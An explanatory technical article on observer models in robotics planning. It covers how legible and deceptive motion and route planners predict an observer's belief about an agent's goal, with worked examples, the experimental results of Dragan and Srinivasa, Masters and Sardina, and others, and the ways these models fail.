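# Observer models in legible and deceptive planning, and what happens when they are wrong

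## How a planner predicts what an observer will believe

Legible planning and deceptive planning are branches of robotics and automated planning in which a program chooses an agent's actions partly for what an observer will conclude from them. The agent may be a robot arm, a delivery vehicle or a video game character, and the observer is usually trying to work out its goal. A legible plan lets the observer infer that goal early and confidently, which helps when a person and a robot share a workbench. A deceptive plan keeps the observer from believing that the agent is pursuing its true goal. The usual examples are games and military operations, but a courier robot that conceals which office it is visiting would also count.

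Legible and deceptive planners both have to predict a belief they cannot inspect. They do this with an observer model, which describes how an observer turns observed actions into beliefs about the goal. Most of the field uses the same model or a close variant of it, in which the observer assumes the agent is roughly efficient and infers its goal by Bayes' rule. Real observers may reason differently. If they do, the model is misspecified, and a plan that is legible or deceptive under the model may be neither in practice.

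### One arm, two bottles

Suppose a robot arm has to fetch bottle A from a table that also holds bottle B. A is on the left and B is on the right, each 10 units of travel from the robot's hand. An observer across the table wants to know as soon as possible which bottle the robot will take, so that they can leave it alone. The two bottles are the candidate goals, meaning the goals that the planner assumes the observer will consider.

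The predictable plan is the one that an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and it is usually the most efficient. If the robot is fetching bottle A, that plan is a straight reach. An observer who does not know the goal learns little from the first few centimetres of this reach, because a straight reach for B begins in much the same way. A legible plan gives up some efficiency to make the goal clearer, so the hand swings out to the left, away from B, and then curves in on A. A deceptive planner could instead send the hand towards B, which serves as a decoy goal, and turn it late, or send it up the middle so that both bottles stay equally likely for as long as possible.

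Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that predictability and legibility can conflict. Predictability depends on inferring the action from the goal, whereas legibility depends on inferring the goal from the action. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting, which is a habitual scrawl that a friend would predict in a diary, but slower and clearer in a note meant for others.

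They also tested the difference with 432 online participants, in a scene much like this one. For each of three characters (a moving dot, a two-armed robot named HERB and a human), they prepared one reach that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility. One group of participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct answers scored more the earlier they came. The legible reaches averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, where random guessing would have earned about 2.5. The effect was in the direction the theory predicts but small, with the choice of reach accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

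### From cost to belief

The standard observer model turns costs into probabilities. It comes from an idea in developmental psychology that György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues called the principle of rational action. People expect an agent to pursue its goal by the most efficient means that the situation allows. Infants of six to twelve months already expect this, even when the agent is a plain shape moving on a screen. If they know any two of the goal, the action and the surroundings, they can infer the third.

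Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, made the idea quantitative. A planner computes actions from a goal. They proposed that an observer runs this computation backwards to infer which goal would have made the actions a sensible plan. They had 16 people watch dots move through small mazes towards one of three marked goals, and rate the goals at chosen moments. In one maze, a solid wall stands in the way and the dot goes around it. This does little to distinguish between the two goals on the far side, since both require the detour. In another maze, the wall has a gap. If the dot still goes around, people treat the unused short cut as evidence against the goal it leads to, and rate that goal lower. The ratings followed the model closely on this and on most other points.

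Dragan and Srinivasa carried the idea over to robot arms. Call the start S, the hand's present position Q and a candidate goal G. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the observer's probability for each goal after seeing some of the motion:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(G) is the prior, the probability the observer gave to G before the hand moved. The remaining factor, the probability of this path if the goal is G, is harder to calculate.

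Suppose that the observer takes the agent to be Boltzmann-rational, that is, to choose each option with a probability that falls exponentially with its cost. A complete path of cost C then has a weight of exp(−C/α). The number α, the efficiency parameter, sets how much waste the observer tolerates. Near zero, the observer expects only optimal behaviour; when α is large, almost anything will do. To find how probable the observed beginning is, add up the weights of all paths from S to G that begin in this way, and divide by the weights of all paths from S to G whatsoever. Both sums run over infinitely many paths. Dragan and Srinivasa get around this with Laplace's method, which replaces each sum by a constant times the weight of its cheapest path. After that, only three costs remain:

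excess(G) = cost already spent + cheapest cost from Q to G − cheapest cost from S to G

P(G | path so far) = P(G) × exp(−excess(G)/α) ÷ Z

Z is the same product summed over all candidate goals, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The excess cost is the cost of reaching G by the observed route minus the cost of reaching it by the best route. Dragan and Srinivasa write the formula without α, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Baker and colleagues use a parameter β that, unlike α, is high for an agent that rarely errs. The modeller also chooses how to define cost. In the bottle scene, it is the length of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use half the squared speed, summed over time, which favours a straight line at a constant speed.

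The hand now travels 4 units straight towards A, leaving it 6 units from A and 8 from B. Reaching A would cost 4 + 6 = 10, the same as the best route, so the excess is 0. Reaching B would cost 4 + 8 = 12, an excess of 2. With equal priors and α = 1, the weights are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−2) = 0.135, so A's probability is 1 ÷ 1.135, or 0.88. After the same motion, an observer with α = 4 would give A only 0.62, because such an observer thinks an agent bound for B might easily waste 2 units. An observer with α = 0.5 would give A 0.98.

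### Why the past drops out

The cost already spent adds the same amount to every goal's excess cost. It therefore multiplies the weight of A, the weight of B and their sum Z by the same factor, exp(−spent/α), which cancels when each weight is divided by Z. If the hand had wandered for 30 units before reaching the same spot, the excess costs would be 26 and 28 instead of 0 and 2, but A's probability would still be 0.88. This observer's belief depends only on where the hand started and where it is now.

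Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, proved a version of this for route planning and found it counter-intuitive. In their example, a traveller criss-crosses an airport terminal for a newspaper and a coffee. A surveillance system can rank the gates the traveller may be heading for knowing only where the traveller entered and where they are now. Ignoring the rest of the route preserves only the ranking, not the probabilities, because their probability formula, taken from Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner's work on plan recognition, differs slightly from the plain exponential. With the plain exponential, the probabilities would also stay the same. The proof requires a known start, observations that fully determine the agent's state, and a route whose steps happen in the order observed. Positions on a map meet these conditions. General task planning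 may not, since an agent can sometimes reorder its steps or carry out two at once.

This lets a planner compute the observer's belief at every point on the table before the hand moves. Masters and Sardina give a formula for the distance from a goal within which that goal must be the most probable. For two bottles equally far from the start, this is half the distance between them, or about 4.2 units here. Once the hand is that close to A, the modelled observer favours A, whatever path the hand took.

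The result is more doubtful as psychology. Someone who watched a hand loop about for 30 units might well stop asking which bottle it was reaching for and wonder whether the arm was faulty. The formula doesn't allow for this, because it divides the observer's belief among the listed goals however badly they all explain the motion. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the cost of an exaggerated path. Masters and Sardina concede a milder form of the objection. A traveller who walks directly towards a gate should arguably be given a higher probability of heading there than one who has zigzagged between many others, but their formula gives both the same probability.

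### Scoring a whole path

The posterior describes a single moment. To compare whole paths, Dragan and Srinivasa average the true goal's probability over the duration of the motion, T, and give the early moments more weight:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

The weight T − t falls linearly from T at the start to 0 at the end, so a correct belief counts for more the earlier it comes. In the table below, the hand starts with one of four opening moves of 4 units each, then goes straight to A at a constant speed. The priors are equal and α is 1.

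| First 4 units | Distance left to A | Distance left to B | A's probability at that point | Total cost of reaching A | Legibility score of the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at A | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0.88 | 10.0 | 0.78 |
| 45° to the left of the centre line | 6.4 | 9.4 | 0.95 | 10.4 | 0.84 |
| Up the centre line | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0.50 | 10.6 | 0.62 |
| Straight at B | 8.0 | 6.0 | 0.12 | 12.0 | 0.42 |

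The swing to the left adds 4 per cent to the trip and makes A look slightly less sensible as a goal than the straight reach does, raising its excess from zero to 0.4. It still helps the observer infer A because it makes B look much less sensible, with an excess of 3.4. Animators often use this kind of exaggeration, and in Dragan and Srinivasa's work the optimisation produced it without anyone programming it in. But when three goals are in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbouring goal.

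The simplest deceptive counterpart to the legibility score is illegibility, which Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) define in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* as 1 minus that score. The path that sets off towards B has an illegibility of 0.58. Illegibility does not distinguish an observer who is sure of the wrong bottle from one who cannot decide, though the two will act differently. Yammanuru and colleagues therefore add a separate score for each kind of deception. The decoy score uses the same formula as the legibility score, but with the decoy's probability instead of the true goal's. The ambiguity score is higher when the true goal's probability is closer to those of the other goals. Both also give extra weight to early moments, as the legibility score does.

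The paper by Yammanuru and colleagues also shows how little the observer model has changed in more than a decade. It reuses Dragan and Srinivasa's cost, posterior and T − t weighting, with equal priors, and adds observers who see only part of the scene and may be friends or adversaries. In one test, the goals lay in opposite directions. A path that first headed for a decoy had a legibility score of 0.234, compared with 0.676 for the straight line, and for several steps in the middle the observer model gave the wrong goal a probability close to 1. No person watched the paths, and the scores come from the same posterior that the planner used to choose its path, so they show that the optimiser worked but not whether a person would be fooled. Yammanuru and colleagues call their observer model simplified and static, and ask for more accurate models of human observers.

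Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, replace the posterior based on cost with one based on distance, in which a goal is more probable the nearer the hand is to it, regardless of where the motion started. They use this posterior to rank paths from most ambiguous to most legible, so that a user can ask for any degree in between. They too tested their method only in simulation.

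### What the planner can get wrong

Every part of the model is a guess about the observer, including the list of candidate goals. Suppose the person at the table notices a glass directly behind bottle A, but the planner's list doesn't include it. After the first 4 units of a straight reach, the glass and A both have an excess cost of 0, so the observer gives A a probability of 0.47 instead of the 0.88 the planner predicts. The observer may also consider kinds of goals that the planner leaves out. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, the version of the model that best matched people let the agent change its goal along the way, whereas the standard model holds the goal fixed.

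A wrong prior can make the planner's prediction just as inaccurate. If the person knows that the household asks for B nine times out of ten, the same 4 units of motion raise the probability they assign to A to only 0.45, so they still think B is more likely.

The cost function an observer expects is probably the hardest part to get right, because people seldom say what they regard as efficient and may never have thought about it. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, participants rated the straight reach as closer to their expectations for the dot and for the human, but not for the robot HERB. The researchers then asked five more people without technical backgrounds how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One person thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, another thought the robot would move one joint at a time, and a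 third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. Each person had, in effect, a different cost function, so a planner with a single cost function could have matched at most one of them.

The prediction also depends on what the observer knows about the surroundings. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe a rescue robot whose commander follows it on a map without obstacles. If the robot takes an efficient detour around a blocked corridor, the commander could think it is heading for another room. Persiani and Hellström therefore argue that the planner should compute legibility using the commander's model of the task and plan cost using its own.

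A wrong α distorts the prediction even when everything else is right. For example, if a planner assumes α = 1 but the observer's α is 4, the planner will predict a belief of 0.88 when the observer's actual belief is 0.62.

The prediction also depends on what the observer sees. A wall or a narrow field of view may hide part of the motion. Because the model depends heavily on where the motion starts, it also matters when the observer begins watching. Someone who looks up only after the hand has moved the 4 units, and takes that point as the start, has no reason yet to prefer either bottle. Both have an excess cost of 0, so the probability of A is 0.50.

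The planner must also assume when the observer judges. An online observer revises beliefs after each step, while an offline observer judges the whole record once the plan has ended. The legibility score suits an online observer because it gives more weight to early moments. Most methods for recognising goals as a plan unfolds suit this observer too. *WoRD* (2026), one such method for agents that move among obstacles, requires a probability for every candidate goal at each step, and requires that several goals remain possible for as long as the path fits them all. The score means much less for an offline observer. Someone who has the full record of the bottle scene has seen the hand close on A, so even the most successful decoy path doesn't hide the goal from them.

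The planner may also be wrong about whether the observer thinks about the planner. A literal observer, the kind in the formula, assumes that the agent simply pursues its goal and is not acting for an audience. A recursive observer allows that the agent may choose its actions to influence the observer's beliefs. Persiani and Hellström describe these layers as nested sentences. In the first, the observer thinks that the robot's goal is A. A legible planner needs a second layer, in which the robot estimates what the observer thinks. A recursive observer adds a third, which can lead it to a different conclusion from the same movement. If the robot swings wide to the left, a literal observer takes this as a sign that the goal is A, while a recursive observer may take it as a sign that somebody wants A to look like the goal. Whether that makes A more or less likely depends on whether the observer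 regards the robot as a helper or an adversary.

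## A reaching robot that exaggerated too much

The legibility score can rate a hand-drawn path. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), wrote a program that searches for the path with the highest score. With two candidate goals, the program never stopped exaggerating, because each wider swing of the path raised the score. But people who watched the widest swing found the goal no easier to infer and began to doubt that the robot was heading for either object.

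### A search with no end

The search begins with the predictable path, which the program stores as a row of points. In each round it works out which small shift of each point would raise the score fastest, moves the points that way, and spreads the change along the path to keep it smooth. In the bottle scene, with A as the true goal, the shift for the point that the hand reaches at time t is proportional to

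P(A) × P(B) × (T − t) × (slope of cost to B − slope of cost to A)

P(A) and P(B) are the modelled posterior probabilities of A and B at that point, and T − t gives earlier moments more weight. The slope of cost to B is an arrow that points in the direction in which the remaining cost of reaching B rises fastest, and its length shows how fast that cost rises. Each point therefore moves to where the cost of reaching B is higher and the cost of reaching A is lower.

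The proof that this can go on forever uses half the squared speed as the cost. The remaining cost then grows with the square of the distance, so the arrow for each bottle points away from it and gets longer as the hand moves away. Subtracting one arrow from the other cancels the hand's position and leaves an arrow from B towards A that is the same everywhere on the table. The probabilities that multiply this arrow shrink the shift as B becomes less likely, but never to zero. Every path can therefore become more legible by moving further out, so no finite path is best and the cost grows without limit.

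Under this cost, each extra unit of movement in the direction from B to A also multiplies the modelled odds of A over B by a constant factor. If the odds start even and each unit doubles them, they reach about 1,000 to 1 after ten units and about a million to 1 after twenty, even though the hand may by then be far from the table.

The exaggeration grows without limit only if the goal has no neighbour on one side and the cost function allows it. When a goal has a neighbour on each side, the path stays straight. Using path length as the cost, as in the earlier bottle calculations, also limits the exaggeration. No point is more than 8.4 units closer to A than to B, and the hand reaches that difference when it arrives at A, so a wider swing adds nothing.

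The program exaggerates most when a straight reach would reveal least about the goal, such as when the objects are close together or near the hand. It can also exaggerate in an awkward direction. When Dragan and Srinivasa added a penalty for passing close to obstacles, the search still moved the path nearer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that side separated the two goals better.

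### Where people stopped following

Dragan and Srinivasa suspected that people would not interpret motion this exaggerated as the model predicted, and would instead decide that the robot had broken down or was doing something else. They therefore predicted that legibility, as measured with people, would rise with exaggeration at first and then fall.

To test this, they limited the cost of the path to a ceiling, β, and had the program find the most legible path for each of six values of β: 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. The seventh path was the predictable one, which they label β = 0 for simplicity. They recruited 320 people online and analysed the answers of 297, after dropping incomplete data and anyone who failed an attention check. Each person watched one video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it when they felt confident which goal it was heading for. The videos ran for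 28 seconds, slow enough that differences in reaction time mattered little. They scored the answers by the same rule as in the experiment with the dot, HERB and the human.

Exaggeration helped more than it had in that experiment. Dragan and Srinivasa's 2014 article reports that the choice of path explained about 20 per cent of the variation in scores, against 2 per cent before. Every path with a ceiling of 20 or more beat the predictable path, and the average score peaked at β = 40, then levelled off instead of falling. The averages all lay between 15 and 27 points, and a statistical test put any drop between β = 40 and β = 320 at less than 2.81 points, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.05). Raising the ceiling eightfold did not improve scores, but it did not seem to confuse anyone either.

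However, the scores contain almost no information about the middle of the widest swings, because each viewer answered only once, at a moment they chose, and people did not choose the middle. According to the 2013 account, they either guessed near the start or waited until the end, but according to the text of the 2014 article, the great majority stopped near the start. Viewers who guessed early had seen the dot set off away from the other object, which is a good clue, and answered before it strayed far, while those who guessed late could see it arriving.

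Dragan and Srinivasa therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people, using only the paths for β = 0, 40 and 320. Everyone watched exactly the first half of the motion. They then guessed the robot's goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and rated how strongly they believed the robot was going for neither object. With wrong answers counted against the total, confidence differed across the three paths (p = 0.03) and was highest at β = 40.

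Dragan and Srinivasa report that confidence was significantly higher at β = 40, but the p-value they print can't be right (t(57) = 2.43, p = 0.45). A p-value of 0.45 would mean no significant difference. A t of 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, or a little under 0.05 after a standard correction for comparing three groups, so the most likely explanation is that 0.045 was misprinted as 0.45. The 2014 article and Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), repeat the figure. None of the three makes clear which of the other two paths was compared with β = 40, so the drop in confidence between β = 40 and β = 320 is less secure than the text suggests.

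The answers about "neither" are much stronger evidence. People believed far more strongly that the robot was going for neither object when they saw the β = 320 path than when they saw the β = 40 path (t(57) = 5.7, p < 0.001). Every group answered this question, so although it may have suggested the idea to some people, that can't explain the difference between groups.

### A third hypothesis

The two-goal model cannot represent this belief. An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how much that can matter. Suppose the observer also considers "neither goal" and gives it a weight of exp(−4), or about 0.018, however the hand moves. The weight is constant because an observer who thinks the robot is faulty doesn't expect any particular path. The two objects have equal priors, and α is 1.

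| Path so far | Excess cost, true goal | Excess cost, other goal | True goal's probability, two goals only | True goal's probability with "neither" added | Probability of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild swing | 0.5 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Wide swing | 5 | 12 | 0.999 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The extra hypothesis barely changes the observer's beliefs when the swing is mild. On the wide swing, the observer in this example assigns it most of the probability, because the motion fits neither object well. The two-goal model compares the true goal only with the other object, which fits the motion even worse. The model's probability for the true goal therefore rises to 0.999, while the observer considers both objects unlikely.

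Giving "neither" a fixed weight also makes the observer's probabilities depend on the robot's path so far again. The cost of that path lowers the weight of both objects but not that of "neither", so it no longer cancels out. After the 30 units of wandering in the earlier example, the standard observer still gives bottle A a probability of 0.88, but an observer who considers "neither" gives it almost none.

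### A ceiling on cost

Dragan and Srinivasa kept the ceiling β rather than building the third hypothesis into their planner. They call the set of paths below the ceiling a trust region, because it is where they trust the observer model. While the path is under the ceiling, the search runs as before. Once the path reaches it, the program removes the part of each step that would raise the cost and keeps the rest. The search can still exchange one shape for another of the same cost, but it can't raise the score by adding unlimited travel.

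Dragan's thesis explains why this limit can stand in for the missing hypothesis, which she calls "something else". The excess cost at any point along a path is never greater than the excess cost of the whole path. Limiting the total therefore also limits how bad the true goal can look along the way, and so how much the observer can come to believe in "something else". In the illustration above, a planner that keeps the true goal's total excess cost at or below 2 also keeps the probability of "neither" at or below 0.12.

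Later planners have kept the idea in other forms. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) reuses the legibility score but leaves out the penalty on path cost that Dragan and her colleagues added, because its planner's own trajectory cost already rules out very long paths.

It is hard to know where to set the ceiling. Dragan and Srinivasa found β = 40 by showing people paths, and that value is specific to one scene with a dot and two goals. In their 2014 article, they list finding β as an open problem and suggest learning it from the user or basing it on how ambiguous the predictable path is. They also suspect that it should be lower for human movement. In the experiment with three characters, exaggeration helped least when a person did the reaching. In that case, viewers usually named the right object but took longer to commit to an answer,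 perhaps because people have firm expectations of how a human arm moves. A planner with adjustable legibility, like the one by Shi and colleagues, could make the tuning easier, but someone would still have to show the motions to people, which Shi and colleagues leave to future work.

Even a well-chosen ceiling doesn't correct the observer model. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that it keeps the planner away from paths on which the model fails, but doesn't capture what people infer when they see such a path. It therefore wouldn't help a robot that has to take a strange route for some other reason. Dragan points out that a full Bayesian treatment of "something else" would still require tuning, because the planner would need a prior for that hypothesis. The right setting may also change as people get used to a robot and come to expect different movements from it.

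### Arms with many joints

A ceiling on cost depends on the right cost function, which is much harder to find for an arm than for a dot. Dragan and Srinivasa also ran the search on a seven-jointed arm, where legibility involves the elbow and the angle of the wrist as well as the position of the hand. The hand traced much the same exaggerated curve as the dot. They advise caution about this result because they do not know how people expect such an arm to move. A path that is straight in joint angles can look odd to an observer, especially on a robot that is not built like a person. If the cost function is wrong, the ceiling may allow confusing movements and exclude understandable ones.

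Moderate exaggeration seems to help people work out what a real arm is reaching for. Dragan had 18 people prepare tea orders with HERB, the two-armed robot from the earlier experiment. HERB reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33 per cent sooner with the legible motion than with the predictable one (p = 0.01). When the cups were well apart, there was no difference, since the predictable motion was already clear enough. The study compared only one legible motion with one predictable motion for each reach, so it doesn't show how much exaggeration is too much for this arm.

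*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no such benefit. Its 60 participants supervised a seven-jointed arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes, and pushed it to correct its path when they thought it was about to make a mistake. For the legible condition, the researchers optimised the legibility score until it converged. Legibility did not significantly affect how well participants could tell whether the robot was about to succeed or fail. It also did not make them step in sooner. With the more reliable version of the robot, they made their first correction after an average of 13.6 seconds for legible motion and 13.5 seconds for predictable motion.

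This is weak evidence that legibility fails on such arms. Each combination of reliability and motion type had only 10 participants, and Wang and colleagues name the small groups as a possible reason for the missing effect. The task also suited the legibility score poorly. In half of the planned failures, the arm was heading for a spot near the correct hole but outside all of the holes, so the correct answer was "none of the candidate goals". A swing that helps observers tell one hole from another does little to reveal such a miss.

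The nearest later parallel to the β experiment comes from shared control, in which a person steers a robot with a joystick while the robot adds a push towards the goal it infers the person has. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used legible motion to show people which goal the robot had inferred. In a simulation with 20 participants and two objects very close together, legibility had a weight of 0, 5 or 10 in the robot's choice of movement. Halfway through, participants named the inferred goal correctly in 54, 96 and 99 per cent of trials. They rated the strongest setting as the most intuitive, at 8.35 out of 10 against 6.70 for the middle one. But the quality of the collaboration scored 7.00 at the middle setting and 6.95 at the strongest, and some participants found the strongest overly assertive.

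The levelling off in accuracy means little, because 96 per cent leaves almost no room for improvement. The complaints about assertiveness are more informative, since they come from people who understood the robot well and still wanted less exaggeration. The robot can't wander off, however heavily legibility counts, because at every step it chooses only among directions within a cone around the direct line to the goal. Liu and colleagues then tried a mild setting on a real six-jointed arm with 15 people. Participants used 27 per cent less effort on the controls, but the task took 12 per cent longer. They did not test stronger settings on the arm, but they conclude that designers should tune legibility to the task rather than maximise it.

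*Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024) tested legible motion in crowded scenes. Forty people watched real Baxter robots reach for one of 5 well-spaced objects or one of 20 bunched together, and guessed the target after the arm stopped partway. The study compared a new planner, which steers the hand away from the other objects, with an established one that uses a different score from Dragan and Srinivasa's. With both planners, guesses were significantly further from the true target in the crowded scene. The planners did equally well with 5 objects, but the new one did better with 20, so the results with few objects didn't predict the results with many. Many participants still found the new planner's sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother movements, and many of these suggested straight lines. Dragan had expected something similar in her thesis. She argued that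 as a scene fills up, optimising for legibility gains little over moving predictably, because almost any swing away from one object is a swing towards another.

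## Route planners and the efficiency the observer expects

Route planners use much the same observer model to hide a destination. Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), imagine a convoy escorting an important person to one of five places. An opponent follows the convoy on a map and will send an assassin once the destination is clear. The convoy has to arrive eventually, so its planner can only delay when the opponent works out where it is going.

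Their observer compares costs. For each candidate goal G, it calculates

cost difference(G) = cheapest cost from here to G − cheapest cost from the start to G

and considers the goal with the lowest difference the most probable. This is the excess cost without the cost already spent, so the two measures rank the goals identically. The efficiency parameter α plays no part in the ranking. With equal priors, a strict observer and a tolerant one put the goals in the same order and differ only in how confident they are.

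### The last deceptive point

Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if it leaves the true goal more probable than every other candidate, and deceptive otherwise. With equal priors, every route is deceptive at the start, where all goals are equally probable, and truthful on arrival. The last deceptive point lies somewhere in between, and after it the true goal remains the most probable.

Masters and Sardina measure how much of the shortest trip the traveller has completed by the last deceptive point, so circling a decoy does not improve a route's score. Comparing routes by the number of steps before that point would be misleading. Suppose one route stays deceptive until step 312 and then has 200 steps to go, while another stays deceptive until step 203 and has 10 to go. The first deceives for longer but gives the opponent twenty times as much warning.

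The map limits how late the last deceptive point can come. Let a be the cheapest cost from the start to the true goal, b the cheapest cost from the start to the decoy, and c the cheapest cost between the two goals. On the shortest path between the goals, a traveller at distance r from the true goal is c − r from the decoy. The two goals are equally probable where their cost differences match:

r − a = (c − r) − b, so r = (c + a − b) ÷ 2

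Once the traveller is closer to the true goal than r, the true goal must be the most probable, whatever route the traveller took. If there are several decoys, r is the smallest of the values they give. For two goals 10 apart and both 20 from the start, the radius is (10 + 20 − 20) ÷ 2 = 5. A decoy 26 from the start would reduce it to 2, and one 14 from the start would increase it to 8. The ideal decoy lies directly beyond the true goal. In this example it would be 30 from the start, which makes the radius 0, so the traveller can hide its goal until it stops.

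This guarantee depends on the observer as well as the map. The observer must see the whole trip, know where it started, and consider the same goals and travel costs as the planner. The observer must also expect an efficient traveller and not suspect deception. Masters and Sardina acknowledge these last two conditions as limitations, but think them reasonable for a first encounter. The proof also requires travel to cost the same in both directions, so it may not hold on maps with one-way streets.

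Equal priors matter too. If the observer turns costs into probabilities with the plain exponential formula, the radius becomes

r = (c + a − b) ÷ 2 − (α ÷ 2) × ln(prior of the decoy ÷ prior of the true goal)

If the observer initially thinks the decoy nine times as likely as the true goal, the radius in the example shrinks from 5 to 3.9 when α is 1, and to 0.6 when α is 4. With equal priors the logarithm is zero, so α has no effect.

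### Four deceptive routes

Masters and Sardina compared four ways of planning a deceptive route on 50 problems from two video game maps, adding three goals at random places to each problem. One method visits the decoy first. The other three head for a target point at the edge of the radius, between the true goal and the decoy. The table shows how many routes were still deceptive halfway to the radius and just before it.

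| Route | Average cost | Deceptive halfway to the radius | Deceptive just before the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Decoy first, then the true goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Target point, by the shortest route | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Target point, favouring the decoy's side | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| Target point, avoiding all truthful steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

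A route that avoided all truthful steps was only 15 per cent longer than the shortest route, while one that visited the decoy was 74 per cent longer. The first route took far longer to compute, mainly because the program worked out the probabilities as it went. Preparing a map of the probabilities in advance would remove much of the delay.

The percentages come from Ramírez and Geffner's recognition method, which is the observer model the planner assumed. Masters and Sardina didn't test the routes on people, but they point out that a person would judge some of them differently. In the example with goals 10 apart, a person choosing between the two goals would rule out the decoy once the traveller had visited it and carried on, with a distance of 10 still to go. The recognition method doesn't account for the traveller's failure to stop, and rates the decoy as more likely until the traveller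 is 5 from the true goal. Masters and Sardina suggest that the direct route to the target point might fool a person for longer.

### An observer who allows for waste

The last deceptive point depends on which goal the observer considers most probable, but not on how much more probable it is than the others. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, built a planner that uses the probabilities themselves, so α matters. The planner also handles chance, such as a road that may be slow.

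They describe the observer by its priors, its cost function and α. To work out what this observer expects, they use the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out probabilities that fit what is known. The observer expects an agent heading for G to follow the policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each place, that minimises the expected total of

cost of the action − α × entropy of the choice

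while reaching G with the highest possible probability. Entropy measures randomness. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action in that place, and highest if it picks among the actions evenly. The larger α is, the more random the movement that the observer expects.

Without chance in the environment, a complete route has a probability proportional to exp(−cost/α), as in the standard model. But where Dragan and Srinivasa replaced the sum over all paths with its cheapest member, Savas and colleagues keep the whole sum. They compute a value V for each place and goal, which takes in every route from that place to that goal, wasteful ones included. The posterior is then

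P(G | route so far) ∝ P(G) × exp((V from here to G − V from the start to G) ÷ α)

The paper prints this formula without the division by α, although its own definition of V requires it.

A value of α is hard to interpret without knowing the cost of a step, since doubling every cost has the same effect as halving α. Savas and colleagues set the cost of each grid step to 10 in their first demonstration, so an α of 5 equals the cost of half a step.

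### A charge for each step

The planner turns deception into a cost that the agent pays at every step. For exaggeration, which means pretending to head for a decoy, the charge is

1 + P(true goal) − highest P among the other goals

The penalty ranges from 0, when the observer is certain of a decoy, to 2, when the observer is certain of the true goal. For ambiguity, the penalty is the sum of the differences in probability between all pairs of goals, which is 0 when all goals are equally likely.

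A linear program then finds the plan with the lowest total charge. This is an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are sums of variables times constants. Here the variables are the expected numbers of times that the agent takes each action in each place. One set of constraints balances arrivals and departures at every place, and another makes the agent reach its true goal with the highest possible probability. The solution is the best overall, whereas a method that improves a path gradually can get stuck on one that is good but not the best. Because an agent could loiter wherever the charge is zero without raising the total, a second linear program picks the shortest of the equally deceptive plans. In each place, the agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to the expected number of times it takes that action there.

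This works because the modelled observer's belief depends only on the agent's start and current position, so each position has a fixed penalty. If the observer remembered that the agent had passed the decoy, the penalty at the next corner would depend on the agent's route. The program would then need separate variables for each relevant history and could become much larger.

Savas and colleagues can also reduce the penalty for places further from the start, which makes the planner more likely to take a long route. With a reduction of 20 per cent per step and α set to 6, its route visited the decoy first, as in Masters and Sardina's simplest strategy.

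### The cost of a wrong α

Suppose the planner assumes α = 1 and chooses a route that at some point has an excess cost of 3 for the true goal and 0 for the decoy. With equal priors and the plain exponential formula, the true goal's probability is exp(−3) ÷ (1 + exp(−3)), or 0.05. If the observer's α is actually 4, the exponent is −3/4 and the probability is 0.32. The planner would calculate an exaggeration charge of about 0.1 per step, but the charge for this observer is 0.64.

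How much this matters depends on what the opponent can do. An opponent who can guard only one place would choose the decoy whether α were 1 or 4. An opponent who can guard every place they think has at least a one-in-four chance of being the goal would leave the true goal open if α were 1, but guard it if α were 4.

The next table adds other values of α for two goals that are 10 apart and each 20 from the start. The last column is for an agent that has reached the decoy by the shortest route, at which point the true goal's excess cost is 10.

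| Observer's α | True goal's probability at an excess cost of 3 | True goal's probability at the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

To bring the probability back down to 0.05 when α is 4, the planner would need a route with an excess cost of 12 for the true goal and none for the decoy. No such route exists on this map, because the gap between the two excess costs is never more than 10.

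As α grows without limit, the observer expects the agent to move at random whichever goal it is heading for. Any given movement is then equally likely under both goals, so seeing it leaves each goal at its prior probability. The agent can't mislead this observer or reveal its goal through its route, so it may as well go straight to the goal.

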